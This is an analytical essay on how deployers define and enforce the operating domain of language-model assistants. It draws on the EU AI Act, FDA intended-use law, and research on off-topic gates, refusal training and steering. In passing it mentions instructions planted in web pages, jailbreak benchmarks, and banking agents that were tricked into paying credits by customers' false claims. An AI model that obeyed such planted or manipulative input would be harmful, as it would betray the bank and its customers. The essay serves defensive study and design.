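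Legal 500 reported on 20 November 2026 that the consultation on the guidelines had closed in July and that the Commission had not yet adopted a final version. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### When a deployer changes the purpose

The bank may also use a system for something its provider never intended. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company takes on the obligations of a provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

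This can happen without any development work. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the examples of using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose and creating an agent that sifts CVs. An ordinary deployer's duties are fairly light, such as telling people that AI is involved in decisions about them and assigning competent staff to oversee it. A provider has to manage the risks of the specific product, write detailed technical documentation, have its conformity assessed, and register it in an EU database. Under this rule, a loan officer who pastes applications into a general chatbot and asks it to rank them by credit risk could make the bank take on all of a provider's duties.

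The bank would struggle to meet them alone, because it knows little about how the supplier built the model. According to Legal 500, the Digital Omnibus now requires the original provider to give specified information, technical access and help to a company that takes on its role for a high-risk system. The revised Article 25 also requires written contracts with the suppliers of models and other components, and a breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

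Responsibility is less clear when the original product was broadly marketed. DLA Piper reasons that the user of a general-purpose system determines its specific use, and so defines its intended purpose. But the part of Article 25 on changes of purpose covers only systems that were not already high-risk. If the Commission treats a broadly marketed assistant as high-risk from the start, then on a literal reading a bank that uses it to rank loan applicants hasn't made it high-risk, and the provider's duties stay with the seller. If the seller had consistently excluded credit scoring, those duties would pass to the bank. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may resolve this.

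### Intended use in American medical-device law

American law on medical devices uses a similar concept, intended use. Software can count as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Officials can infer that intention from labels, advertisements and other evidence, so a disclaimer doesn't necessarily keep software from counting as a device.

The intended use also determines what the maker has to show. Khlaaf's submission to NTIA mentions infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to a patient at a controlled rate. Their makers must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a safety case, which argues from documented evidence that the pump is safe. She says such a process results in a formal qualification of a system for its intended application.

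A user can take a language model outside its intended application in the middle of a conversation. Zhou considers an assistant that answers questions about configuring a platform for running clinical trials. A user might ask it for a diagnosis or a choice of treatment, and an answer could breach regulations or professional norms even if it was medically correct. Zhou therefore treats "out of scope" advice as a risk separate from factual error, and wants developers to test whether the assistant refuses or redirects such questions. According to Zhou, guidance from the FDA and other bodies sets out what developers must demonstrate, including robustness and continued monitoring, but not how to test a language-model feature.

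### A declared purpose does not limit behaviour

The trial platform's assistant illustrates the main objection to this view. Its makers can declare that it is only for configuration questions, but the model may still produce a diagnosis when someone asks for one.

An intended purpose appears in contracts, brochures and technical files that aren't part of the model's input when it answers, and copying it into the system prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Training doesn't guarantee this either. As Khlaaf observes, the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it will learn, so engineers can't infer its behaviour from their own intentions.

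The purpose of a language model application is also far easier to change than that of most products. The owner of a car with automated parking can't make it drive on motorways just by asking, but a user can turn a bank's assistant into a homework tutor with one sentence, unless something blocks the message or the answer. The declared domain can therefore differ greatly from the enforced domain, even when all the documentation is in order.

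European lawmakers have accepted this objection for one class of output. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that a provider breaks the rule if such material is the system's intended purpose. But a provider can also break it without any such intention, if two conditions hold:

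- the output is a reasonably foreseeable result that people can reproduce without significant technical modification;
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent it.

The law's explanatory recitals give examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. The examples also include usage restrictions, but William Fry doubts that a provider relying on contractual terms alone could show that its safeguards were adequate. For this material, at least, a provider has to control what the system does.

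This rule would be difficult to extend to everything a deployer might want to exclude. Lawmakers could describe the prohibited images in a few lines, and there is broad agreement about the harm. "Tax advice that a bank's assistant shouldn't have given" is much harder to define, and the same answer might be acceptable from an accountant's assistant. Most out-of-domain requests are out-of-domain only because of the application's declared purpose.

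### Assigning responsibility

Defenders of the view can reply that a declaration is useful even if it doesn't constrain the model, because it establishes who is responsible for what. A lift often has a plate marked "8 persons, 630 kg". The plate can't stop a ninth person from getting in, but the manufacturer can use the limit to decide what load to test, an inspector to decide what to check, and a court to decide who was at fault in an accident. Many lifts also have a sensor that keeps the doors open when the load is too heavy, but someone has to decide on the limit before the sensor can be set.

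Khlaaf's submission to NTIA makes a similar case. She argues that auditors should verify specific claims, using benchmarks only as evidence for or against them, and that a claim may hold only within a stated scope. Unless someone has said clearly how people will use a system, nobody can decide how far those people need to trust it. Suppose the bank claims that its assistant correctly explains the fees on personal accounts. An auditor can compare the assistant's answers to 1,000 fee questions with the price list and report the error rate. A claim that the assistant is "helpful" is too vague to test this way.

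Responsibility can also lead indirectly to constraints. If a bank may have to pay for its chatbot's wrong answers, or would take on a provider's duties if staff used the assistant to rank borrowers, it has a financial reason to install a domain gate even if the law doesn't specify one.

But this works only on people whom the law can reach and who have something to lose. A stranger who plants instructions in a web page is unlikely to care about the bank's terms. Private individuals are also largely outside the scheme, because the AI Act's obligations for deployers don't cover purely personal, non-professional use. If someone at home asks a general chatbot whether a lump could be cancer, no deployer is responsible. That leaves the provider, whose duties depend partly on how it described the product.

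Responsibility also tends to take effect after the harm. That may be acceptable when the assistant explains a fee wrongly, because the bank can refund it, but responsibility is a poor substitute for prevention when the assistant can recommend a dose of medicine or transfer a customer's savings.

Another difficulty is the amount of work this view requires. Mock and colleagues warn that developers can build applications on these models so quickly and easily that they won't always do careful quality assurance. Khlaaf herself thinks the full safety process used for critical systems would be too rigorous for less critical ones. Many small applications will therefore probably have a declared purpose but little evidence that they serve it well. That may be reasonable for a tool that suggests names for pets, but its declared purpose is then little more than advertising.

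The view is weakest for a company that sells one assistant for every purpose, because the application's domain is then as wide as the model's, and moving the boundary from the model to the application achieves nothing. The company can divide its product into narrower services and assess each one, or accept responsibility for every use it hasn't clearly excluded. The Commission's draft would push it to make that choice, but if it accepts responsibility, it still can't test every use.

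## What a description of the operating domain would contain

A bank that doesn't want to be responsible for every conceivable use of its assistant has to write down what the assistant is for, in enough detail that someone can test it. According to the survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025), the field still needs a widely accepted way to define an agent's scope. The survey suggests nested labels, such as "household domain", then "object manipulation", then "indoor". These labels help researchers decide which studies they can compare, but nobody could use "banking, then cards" to decide whether the assistant should answer a particular message.

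*AgentOmnia* (2026), which built tasks for software agents, used a stricter rule. It kept a domain only if the domain had identifiable things with attributes, states that an agent could read or change, rules, and a meaningful set of actions. The rule was meant to keep the list of domains from becoming a list of topics. By this rule, "card support" is a domain, while "cards" is only a topic. Card support involves cards and payments, a card can be active, frozen or cancelled, the bank has rules about who may change a card's status, and the assistant can act on the card.

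Eleven dimensions cover most of what a deployer might want to limit: subject, task type, language, user group, stakes of the answer, length and number of turns, file types, sources of documents, tools and permissions, date range of knowledge, and human review. Software can check some of them exactly, while others require someone to interpret the message.

### Conditions that software can look up

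Length is the simplest dimension. The deployer limits the number of characters in a message and the number of messages in a conversation, and software counts them. File types are nearly as easy, since a program can confirm that a file is a PDF. But that check doesn't limit what the PDF contains, which could be a bank statement, a novel or instructions aimed at the model.

The permitted sources of documents are named collections, such as the bank's current price list. If the application records where it got each document, it can check exactly whether the source is permitted, although a permitted source may still contain text written by a stranger.

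Tools and permissions are described as a list of actions with limits on each. The assistant may freeze a card, for example, but only one that belongs to the logged-in customer. Ordinary code can check every action the model attempts against the list and block any that the list doesn't allow, whatever the customer typed. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of agents that help run computer systems, adds to the list the evidence that the model must collect before it acts. Before ordering a replacement card, the assistant might have to confirm the customer's address.

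Records can partly define the user group, because a database shows who has logged in and which accounts they hold. *FraudBench* (2026), a test of how well banking agents resist fraud, uses a simulated bank where an agent verifies a caller's identity by checking two of four fields. Software can check without error whether the details match, but a match is only evidence that the caller is the customer, because a thief who has tricked the customer into revealing two of those details will also pass.

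Human review can range from approval of every action to a report afterwards. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define four levels:

- the agent only makes suggestions;
- the agent proposes a plan for a person to approve;
- the agent acts within limits and passes on cases where its confidence is low;
- the agent acts alone within its limits and reports afterwards.

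Software can hold back a refund until a staff member approves it, but it can't check whether the staff member read the case. Khlaaf lists nine roles for a human in the loop, including correcting the system, being accountable for it and adding friction, and warns that vague descriptions of the role obscure the risks. A bank that writes only "human review" hasn't specified which of these roles the reviewer has.

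Date range and language are only partly checkable. Documents in the bank's files have dates, so software can restrict retrieval to those now in force. It is harder to tell whether a question depends on recent information. The answer to "Does my card work in Norway?" stays the same for years, until the bank changes its terms. Language-detection software usually works well on full sentences, but a message like "PIN?" contains little evidence of which language the customer is using.

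### Conditions that need a judgement

A deployer can divide subjects finely. In one benchmark task listed by Mock and colleagues, a model sorts bank customers' queries into 77 classes. Even with a list this detailed, a person or program still has to read each message and choose a class.

Task types include explaining, looking up, calculating, comparing, recommending, drafting and acting. A small change in wording can change the task. For example, changing "What does the overdraft cost?" to "Is the overdraft worth what it costs?" changes the task from explaining to recommending.

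Stakes are the hardest to judge because they depend on facts outside the message. Khlaaf grades the severity of harm in four steps from minor to catastrophic, and a deployer could grade answers similarly. But the question "When will my new card arrive?" is trivial for most customers and serious for someone who flies tomorrow with no other way to pay. Software can measure a rough substitute for stakes, such as the amount of money involved.

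A description in formal notation still requires judgement. Tuan and Sanyal define an "agent operational envelope" with five parts: permitted actions, subject domains, safety properties, governance rules and a level of autonomy. Their example is an agent that looks for money laundering. It may flag a suspicious transaction, file two kinds of official report or escalate a case, but it may not approve a loan. Its domains include sanctions and customer identity checks, and one of its safety properties is that it never tells a customer that it has reported them.

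The agent stays within its envelope if all the safety properties and governance rules hold at every step i, and

a_i ∈ Π and domain(s_i) ⊆ Σ,

where a_i is the action, Π the set of permitted actions, s_i the current state and Σ the set of permitted domains. Software can check the first condition by looking up the action in a list. For the second, it has to work out the domain from text. Tuan and Sanyal would extract concepts from the text and look them up in an ontology, a structured description of a field's concepts and rules. They would also have a language model judge whether the agent's response stays within the envelope. The formula is exact, but its inputs depend on fallible interpretation.

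The same division appears when developers specify outputs. *PROMPTEVALS* (Vir, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,087 prompts that developers had shared and used GPT-4o to derive 12,623 criteria for the answers. Code can check that a summary has no more than five highlights, but a person or another model has to judge whether its tone is professional. Because GPT-4o wrote the criteria, the collection is only indirect evidence of what developers want.

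### Khlaaf's five categories

Khlaaf's ODD for AI has five categories: the application, users and other agents, the vector, protected characteristics, and assets. The vector is the part of the system through which a hazard arises or spreads, such as training data or an interface. Assets are what an organisation needs to protect, such as data and money.

Khlaaf designed these categories to find hazards. An assessor chooses an application, works through combinations of the other categories, and asks what could go wrong in each. One of Khlaaf's examples is software that recognises skin cancer. The application is human health, the vector is training data and the protected characteristic is race. The hazard is that the data doesn't adequately represent some groups, so the software may miss cancers on non-white skin. Khlaaf rates the severity of this hazard as critical and its frequency as probable.

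The categories are less useful for deciding whether to admit a message. Khlaaf's sample application areas are as broad as "Finance & Economics", and no category deals directly with task type, conversation length or the dates of documents. The assessor estimates severity for each hazard, so a gate could not check it beforehand.

Khlaaf's categories are better suited to planning tests inside the domain's boundary than to drawing it, as protected characteristics show most clearly. A bank has good reason to test whether its assistant serves older customers worse than younger ones, but it could hardly make "customers under 60" a condition of use. Language is on Khlaaf's list of protected characteristics and is also an ordinary limit in a domain statement, so a bank that plans to write "English only" should consider which customers it would exclude.

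### A card-support assistant

If the bank restricts its assistant to card support, it will probably have to interview staff as well as read its own policies to describe that domain. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats constraints as part of an interface between an AI system and the domain where it works. The paper classifies each constraint as explicit or implicit, predefined or dynamic, and hard or soft. It also distinguishes technical, regulatory, institutional and normative constraints. Normative constraints come from professional judgement and accepted practice.

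"Verify the customer before discussing the account" is an explicit, predefined, hard constraint. An experienced clerk may also ask anyone who reports a lost card whether they have lost others. That habit is a soft constraint that perhaps nobody has written down. Even written rules can need correcting. In one of the case studies by Xu and colleagues, exchanges between a model and human auditors exposed inconsistencies in an audit office's criteria and led to changes in them. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes a similar difficulty in a test where models have to build a banking support agent and elicit the operating rules, which they aren't given.

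After this work, the bank's statement might look like this invented example:

| Dimension | Permitted values | How checked | What happens outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The bank's own cards: loss, theft, delivery, PINs, fees, disputed payments | A classifier or model judges the message in its conversation | The assistant says what it covers and gives a contact for other subjects |
| Task type | Explain a card rule; look up a record; calculate a charge from the price list; freeze or replace a card; open a dispute | A classifier or model judges the request | The assistant declines that task |
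| Language | English and Spanish | Software detects the language, with some errors on short messages | The assistant offers a choice of language or a member of staff |
| User group | Adult cardholders who have logged in | Software reads the account record | The assistant asks the person to log in, or passes a minor to staff |
| Stakes | Errors that the bank can put right, with no more than €500 in dispute | Software reads the amount; a model judges the rest | Staff take over |
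| Length and turns | 2,000 characters a message; 20 customer messages a conversation | Software counts | The assistant asks for a shorter message, or staff take over |
| File types | PDF or JPEG, up to 5 MB | Software inspects the file | The application rejects the file |
| Sources of documents | Current price list, card terms and help pages | Software checks each document's identifier | The application withholds the document from the model |
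| Tools and permissions | Read, freeze or replace the customer's own cards; open disputes on them | Code checks every attempted action | The action fails |
| Date range | Rules now in force; payments from the past 13 months | Software compares dates | Staff take over |
| Human review | Staff approve every refund | Software waits for a recorded approval | The bank pays nothing |

The question "My new card hasn't come. When did you post it?" is clearly inside the domain, since the assistant only has to look up a record. The request "I left my debit card in a taxi. Please freeze it" is also clearly inside, because the customer owns the card and the assistant is allowed to freeze it.

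"Please translate my tenancy agreement into Polish" is clearly outside the operating domain in both subject and task. If the classifier missed it, the exact checks would stop it only by chance, for example if the customer pasted in more than 2,000 characters.

"What did my husband spend on his card last week?" is also plainly outside the domain. The subject and task are acceptable, but the card isn't the customer's. Code will block the lookup even if the model attempts it, so the bank doesn't need to detect the problem from the wording.

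The next message, "Someone stole my card and spent €900 at a shop. Block it, and tell me whether I can sue the shop," is harder to handle. A gate that can only accept or reject the whole message must either pass a request for legal advice to the model or leave the thief with a working card. A better design splits the message so that the assistant freezes the card immediately, passes the dispute to staff because it exceeds €500, and declines to discuss suing.

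Even then, it is unclear what counts as legal advice. The customer will probably also want to know how much of the €900 she must cover herself. That is partly a legal question, but the card terms should contain an answer. The bank could add a sentence allowing the assistant to explain her liability under those terms but not her claims against other people.

The other disputed message is about a fee: "I took out €60, €60 and €200 abroad and you charged me €14. Your website says 3%, so it should be €9.60." Suppose the fee on the price list is 3%, with a minimum of €4 per withdrawal. Each €60 withdrawal costs €4, because 3% would be only €1.80. The €200 withdrawal costs €6, so the bank's total of €14 is correct.

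One reader might classify this message as a card fee question and another as mathematics. The statement permits the assistant to calculate a charge from the price list, so the message is inside the domain. If it had permitted only explanations and lookups, the two readers could reasonably disagree, and the boundary would be harder to state. The bank could reduce the chance of a wrong answer by giving the model a fee calculator, so that it only has to identify the three amounts.

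Of the three requests that the assistant should decline, only the one about the husband's spending falls outside the domain because of a condition that software can check exactly. The translation and the question about suing fall outside because of their subject and task. The exact checks still matter a great deal, since an assistant without a tool for transferring money can't empty an account, however badly it misreads a message. Once the bank has limited the tools, though, most of the remaining risk comes from the subject, task and stakes. For example, the assistant could wrongly tell the customer that she has no claim against the shop in a conversation that meets every exact condition because it is short and in English, the customer is logged in, and the assistant takes no forbidden action.

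The bank can rely less on judgement if it uses buttons and limits in euros, but a classifier or model still has to judge any free text.

### When permitted values don't combine

A bank's rules may allow fewer combinations of values than a table like this implies. If D_i is the set of permitted values for dimension i, a literal reading of the table treats the dimensions as independent and permits every combination in D_1 × D_2 × … × D_11.

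*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from a benchmark of 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. The agent has to find the bank's rules in 698 documents and apply them while talking to a simulated customer. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks to freeze a card. Freezing is normally allowed, but the policy for that card and its transaction history require the agent to cancel the card instead.

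In another task, a customer wants to dispute a payment and raise a credit limit. The agent can do either, but the bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is pending. Many agents handled the requests in the order the customer gave them and failed. Shi and colleagues attribute about 5% of the failures they analysed to ordering mistakes like this, and about 14.5% to complicated dependencies between products and policies. They used language models to explain and group the failures, so these shares are approximate.

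A deployer can write conditional permissions for such cases. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that may use a poorly lit corridor only below a certain speed. A bank whose assistant handles credit limits could permit an increase only when no dispute is pending. Software can check this condition exactly because the bank's records show whether a dispute is pending. The check shouldn't rely on the customer's word, since many agents in the benchmark paid out credits after a customer falsely claimed that the bank had approved all the disputes.

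Combinations are harder to control when they involve subject or task. The card-support statement permits Spanish and permits explanations of card rules. If the bank tested those explanations only in English, the statement allows the Spanish ones without evidence that they are good enough.

Testing every combination soon becomes impossible. With four values for each of the eleven dimensions, there are 4^11, or about 4.2 million, combinations. But there are only 880 pairs of values from different dimensions, and each test message covers 55 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen messages could include every pair. These messages would reveal some bad combinations but could miss problems that need three conditions at once.

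### Evidence that performance varies

The strongest evidence that performance varies along these dimensions is for documents and length. Shi and colleagues gave models either the documents a task needed, about 19 on average, or the simulated bank's entire collection of about 195,000 tokens. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each completed about 33% of tasks with the selected documents, but only about 12% with the whole collection. The models and tasks were the same, so the material in the context must account for most of the difference. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of length and irrelevant documents, but a bank could limit both by restricting what the application retrieves.

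Newer models do better on this kind of work. Qwen3.8 Max has the top score, 51.3%, on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which independently reports results on tasks from the same framework. The published scores don't show whether newer models' scores drop as much when they receive the whole collection.

Performance also varies from task to task. With the necessary documents in its context, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 39.7% of single attempts and completed 26.8% of tasks on all four tries. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, that second figure would have been only about 2.5%. The model was therefore dependable on roughly a quarter of the tasks and much less so on the rest. There seems to be a domain of good performance, but its boundary may not follow subject labels. The failures that Shi and colleagues describe had more to do with unwarranted assumptions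 and dependencies between rules than with subject matter.

Evidence on the other dimensions is weaker. The simulated customers didn't reproduce the range of expertise, local expressions and imperfect grammar of real ones, so the results provide little evidence about user groups. For language, Tuan and Sanyal report that an agent at a Vietnamese bank missed two matches on a United Nations sanctions list because a rule removed the accents from Vietnamese names. The fault was in the configuration, but it affected a kind of input that few people would think to list in a domain statement.

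The limit on stakes doesn't depend on such evidence, because the bank sets it according to how much an error would cost.

A more formal statement doesn't necessarily produce better tests. Tuan and Sanyal used a model to generate sets of 30 test scenarios and checked them against 25 regulatory requirements for each industry and country. The scenarios covered 48.3% of the requirements on average when the model was given a formal ontology and 41% when it was given only the agent's role and industry, but the difference was not statistically significant.

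The bank can measure how its own dimensions affect the assistant's accuracy. Suppose the assistant's true accuracy is 95% on English messages and 90% on Spanish ones. The bank would need about 435 test messages in each language for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Collecting 435 messages for each of the 880 pairs would take about 7,000 messages in all, provided the bank spread the values evenly. A bank can afford that, but someone has to write realistic messages and decide which answers are correct.

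## The view that a boundary can be learned and enforced at the input

The bank can't check some of the conditions in the card-support statement against its records, most importantly the subject and task of each message. According to this view, software can learn to judge them from examples, just as a new clerk can learn which questions belong at the card desk by watching a few hundred customers.

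The software acts as a domain gate. The bank will probably want an allowlist gate, which admits only named subjects, because it can't list every subject that a denylist gate would have to block. But a gate that admits only questions about cards will block "I'm flying to Oslo tomorrow, will everything work?" if it doesn't classify this as a question about using a card abroad. The bank can also add a short denylist of neighbouring subjects, such as lawsuits against shops. Researchers usually call an out-of-domain request "off-topic" or "out-of-scope".

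### Stating the scope in the system prompt

The simplest gate is an instruction in the system prompt. The bank tells the model to discuss only the bank's cards and to give a set reply to any other request. This needs no training data, and the bank can change it in minutes, but the same model both screens the requests and answers them.

In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) tested such instructions on several small models. In one experiment they permitted Mistral-7B to do only certain language tasks, such as summarising a text or judging its sentiment. The model refused 70% of requests to do maths or execute simple programs, and 42% of other excluded requests. It also refused 10% of the permitted ones. When they reversed the rule and permitted only maths and program execution, it refused just 33% of the language tasks.

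Mistral-7B is weak by current standards, but *OffTopicEval* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of refusal, found that even the strongest models it tested were far from reliable.

### Sorting requests into known intents

Older chatbots relied on intent classification. The developer lists the actions the chatbot supports, such as reporting a balance, and collects example messages for each. A classifier assigns every new message to one of these intents, and the chatbot carries out the matching action. If the classifier has no option to reject a message, it will assign even an unrelated one, such as "how are my sports teams doing", to one of the supported intents.

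Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, built a dataset to measure this problem. The dataset, now known as CLINC150, has 22,500 queries that belong to 150 intents and 1,200 that belong to none. They compared three ways to set the out-of-scope queries aside:

- add a 151st class and train it on out-of-scope examples;
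- reject a query if the classifier's probability estimate falls below a threshold;
- use one classifier to decide whether the query is in scope, and another to choose the intent.

With a 151st class for out-of-scope queries, the language model BERT assigned the right intent to 96.9% of in-scope queries but recognised only 40.3% of out-of-scope ones. Using a threshold raised out-of-scope recognition to 52.3%. The chatbot platform Rasa achieved the highest rate, 66%, after the researchers gave it 250 out-of-scope training examples instead of 100.

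The extra class is hard to learn because its members have nothing in common except that they don't belong anywhere else. Good examples are also hard to collect. When Larson and colleagues gave crowd workers tasks designed to produce out-of-scope queries, only about 69% of the resulting queries were out of scope.

They worried more about missing out-of-scope queries than about wrongly rejecting valid ones. A customer who asks about football and hears her bank balance has received a completely wrong response, while a rejected customer can try again. With a general-purpose model, a wrongful refusal is often the worse mistake, because if the gate misses a request for a poem, the customer gets a poem.

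### Comparing the message with the system prompt

A deployer can also build a gate from embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The gate computes one list, s, for the system prompt and another, u, for the user's message, and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = (s · u) / (|s| |u|).

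One method compares each message with the model's instructions and refuses the message if their similarity is below a threshold. This needs no training, but similarity is a poor measure of whether a message is in-domain. The filter could refuse "PIN?" because it has little in common with a long paragraph of card-support instructions, and accept a sonnet about an overdraft because it has quite a lot in common with a banking prompt.

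Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, trained a classifier to judge the relation between the two texts instead. They were working for Singapore's Government Technology Agency and wanted a gate that would be ready before an application had any users, and therefore before anyone had real messages to learn from. Their method has three steps:

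1. The developers describe the problem. They count a message as off-topic if it is irrelevant to the domain or scope in the system prompt, and they list awkward cases such as very short messages.
2. GPT-4o invents system prompts, along with on-topic and off-topic messages for each. Random seed words and varied styles keep the examples from being too alike. This produced more than two million pairs, half of them off-topic.
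3. The developers train a small classifier on some of the pairs. Its output is the probability that a message is off-topic for a given system prompt.

They tried two architectures. A bi-encoder processes the system prompt and the message separately, then compares the results in further layers. A cross-encoder joins the prompt and message into one sequence, so each word of the message can affect how the classifier interprets each word of the system prompt. Both take the system prompt as part of the input, so the bank would not need to retrain the gate to use it for a mortgage assistant.

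Chua and colleagues scored the gates on precision P, the share of blocked messages that were off-topic, and recall R, the share of off-topic messages that the gate blocked. The F1 score combines them as 2PR/(P + R). On 17,201 synthetic test pairs, the cross-encoder had an F1 score of 0.99, the bi-encoder 0.97, and cosine similarity 0.59. Cosine similarity had a precision of 0.97 but blocked only 42% of the off-topic messages.

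GPT-4o mini also did well on this test without being trained for it or shown any examples, classifying the pairs with an F1 of 0.97. The main advantage of the trained gates is probably that they need little compute, only about 0.03 seconds per pair on one modest graphics chip.

The results were weaker on outside data. Chua and colleagues paired prompts from public collections with random system prompts of their own. On three sets of harmful requests, the cross-encoder blocked between 74% and 83%, and the bi-encoder between 86% and 99%. On JailbreakBench, which includes attempts to get around a model's safety training, the cross-encoder's recall was 68% and the bi-encoder's was 82%. Most of these requests should have been easy to block, because a request for hate speech has nothing to do with a topic like healthcare policy. The cross-encoder had been slightly better on the synthetic pairs,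 so the synthetic test didn't predict which gate would do better on outside data.

Chua and colleagues point out that "off-topic" becomes less meaningful if the system prompt is extremely open-ended, such as "Chat about anything". A gate can enforce a scope only if the deployer has stated one.

Their gate also reads one message at a time, so if the assistant asks which card a customer has lost and she replies "the blue one", her reply looks off-topic. They leave longer conversations to future work. The agency has used the gate internally since September 2024, but the published tests use synthetic prompts and public collections rather than the agency's own traffic.

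### Training the model to refuse

The bank can change the model so that it refuses out-of-domain requests itself, instead of putting a classifier in front of it. Yunis and colleagues began with an accept set and a reject set, usually of 2,048 requests each. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model to answer accepted requests correctly and to reply "I cannot answer that" to rejected ones.

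They also adapted circuit breakers, a technique that other researchers had developed for dangerous requests. It changes the model's internal representations, which are the numbers it computes between reading a request and answering it. Let r(x) be the original representation of a request x, and r′(x) the representation in the model under training. For an accepted request x_a, the training penalises any change:

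L_a = ‖r(x_a) − r′(x_a)‖².

For a rejected request x_r, it penalises any remaining resemblance:

L_r = max(0, cos(r(x_r), r′(x_r))).

Once the new representation is at right angles to the old one, the model can no longer answer sensibly and tends to repeat the same words. The bank would therefore need another component to detect the nonsense and replace it with a polite refusal.

A third option was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal representations and leaves the model unchanged. The table gives average results for Mistral-7B when the accept set contained language tasks and the reject set contained only maths and program execution. The results varied a good deal between kinds of task.

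| Method | Permitted requests refused | Excluded requests refused: kinds in the reject set | Excluded requests refused: other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Fine-tuning worked well on the kinds of request the model had learned to refuse, but on other kinds it did worse than the system prompt alone. The researchers wanted the model to refuse everything except the permitted tasks, but it seems to have learned a denylist, something closer to "refuse maths".

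In a further experiment, Yunis and colleagues largely fixed this by drawing a reject set of the same size from more kinds of task. Circuit breakers did better than fine-tuning when the set was narrow, but fine-tuning became much stronger as variety increased. The number of examples mattered less, and most methods worked quite well with as few as 128. A bank collecting rejection examples would therefore do better with 200 requests on fifty subjects than with 2,000 requests for recipes.

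The boundary can also be narrow. Yunis and colleagues trained models to summarise news and refuse every other request, including requests to summarise other texts. The trained methods generally worked when the reject set included the other kinds of summary. For the bank, the reject set would include near misses such as questions about loans, as well as requests for poems and recipes.

Developers can also push a model towards refusal without retraining it. Suh, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *EnSToM*, compared a model's internal activations for refusals and for answers, and averaged the differences to get a vector v. They then added a multiple of it to the activations h while the model was in use:

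h′ = h + C·v.

With only a system prompt, Llama-2-7B refused 28% of off-topic messages and responded properly to 94% of on-topic ones. Adding the vector at a fixed strength raised refusals of off-topic messages to 80% but cut proper responses to on-topic ones to 70%. Suh and colleagues then varied the strength according to how uncertain the model was about the first words of its reply, which gave 71% and 90%, respectively. *Steering to Say No* (2026) measures the same trade-off in models that read images as well as text.

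### Tests on messages that people wrote

Off-topic messages written by language models tend to be easy to detect. In *CantTalkAboutThis*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on 1,080 synthetic dialogues that included attempts to change the subject. Their 43-billion-parameter model scored an F1 of 0.99 on synthetic attempts in banking conversations, although its training had not covered banking. When two experts wrote the attempts, the score fell to 0.84 and the model missed a quarter of them.

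The experts changed the subject more subtly. Sreedhar and colleagues illustrate the difference with an assistant that has just confirmed a flight to Miami. Asking it to recommend a good book is an abrupt change, but asking about the best beaches near Miami follows naturally, even though the assistant is only meant to book flights.

Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) provide a harder test in *Fence*, using real queries from a JPMorgan chatbot that answers questions about a cash-management product. They trained their gate on 250 real queries and 250 synthetic off-topic ones. One model wrote the synthetic queries, another tried to tell them from real ones, and the first model's instructions were revised in response. People labelled the test set of 154 in-scope and 46 off-topic queries.

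The gate, a trained model with one billion parameters, classified 76% of the queries correctly, while admitting everything would have scored 77%. Accuracy is a poor measure here, so Lakara and colleagues also report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. Their gate scored 0.66, against about 0.44 for admitting everything. The gate's accuracy and macro F1 together imply that it refused roughly 22 of the 46 off-topic queries and about 24 of the 154 it should have admitted.

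GPT-5.2, a much larger model working from a prompt, scored 0.45, which implies that it caught only about two of the 46. GPT-5.2 can presumably recognise a question unrelated to cash management, so the off-topic queries were probably close to the subject, and the prompt probably didn't explain where the staff who labelled them drew the line. Lakara and colleagues had another model write the prompt so that careful wording wouldn't favour one system. One test on 200 queries can't establish how gates perform in general, but the result is far below 0.99.

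Fine distinctions also caused trouble for a very different design. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) built a gate that needs no off-topic examples. It learns which internal features usually follow one another from layer to layer when the model reads in-scope text, and flags unusual sequences. It was competitive with an established method on several datasets, but with a two-billion-parameter model its performance fell sharply on the narrow intents of the CLINC150 dataset.

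### When off-topic messages are rare

Even if a gate were 99% accurate, many of its refusals would be wrong if most customers stayed on topic. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 messages, of which 200 are off-topic. The gate catches 99% of the off-topic messages and wrongly refuses 1% of the others. It stops 198 off-topic messages and 98 on-topic ones, so about a third of its 296 refusals are wrong.

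In general, if a share b of messages is off-topic, the gate's recall is R and its false-alarm rate is f, then the share of refusals that are correct is

Rb / (Rb + f(1 − b)).

The result for this gate is 99% when b is one half, as in the synthetic data of Chua and colleagues. When b is 2%, the result for the same gate falls to 67%, because there are 49 good messages for every off-topic one. If the error rates implied by the JPMorgan test applied to the same 10,000 messages, the gate would catch about 96 off-topic messages and refuse roughly 1,500 good ones.

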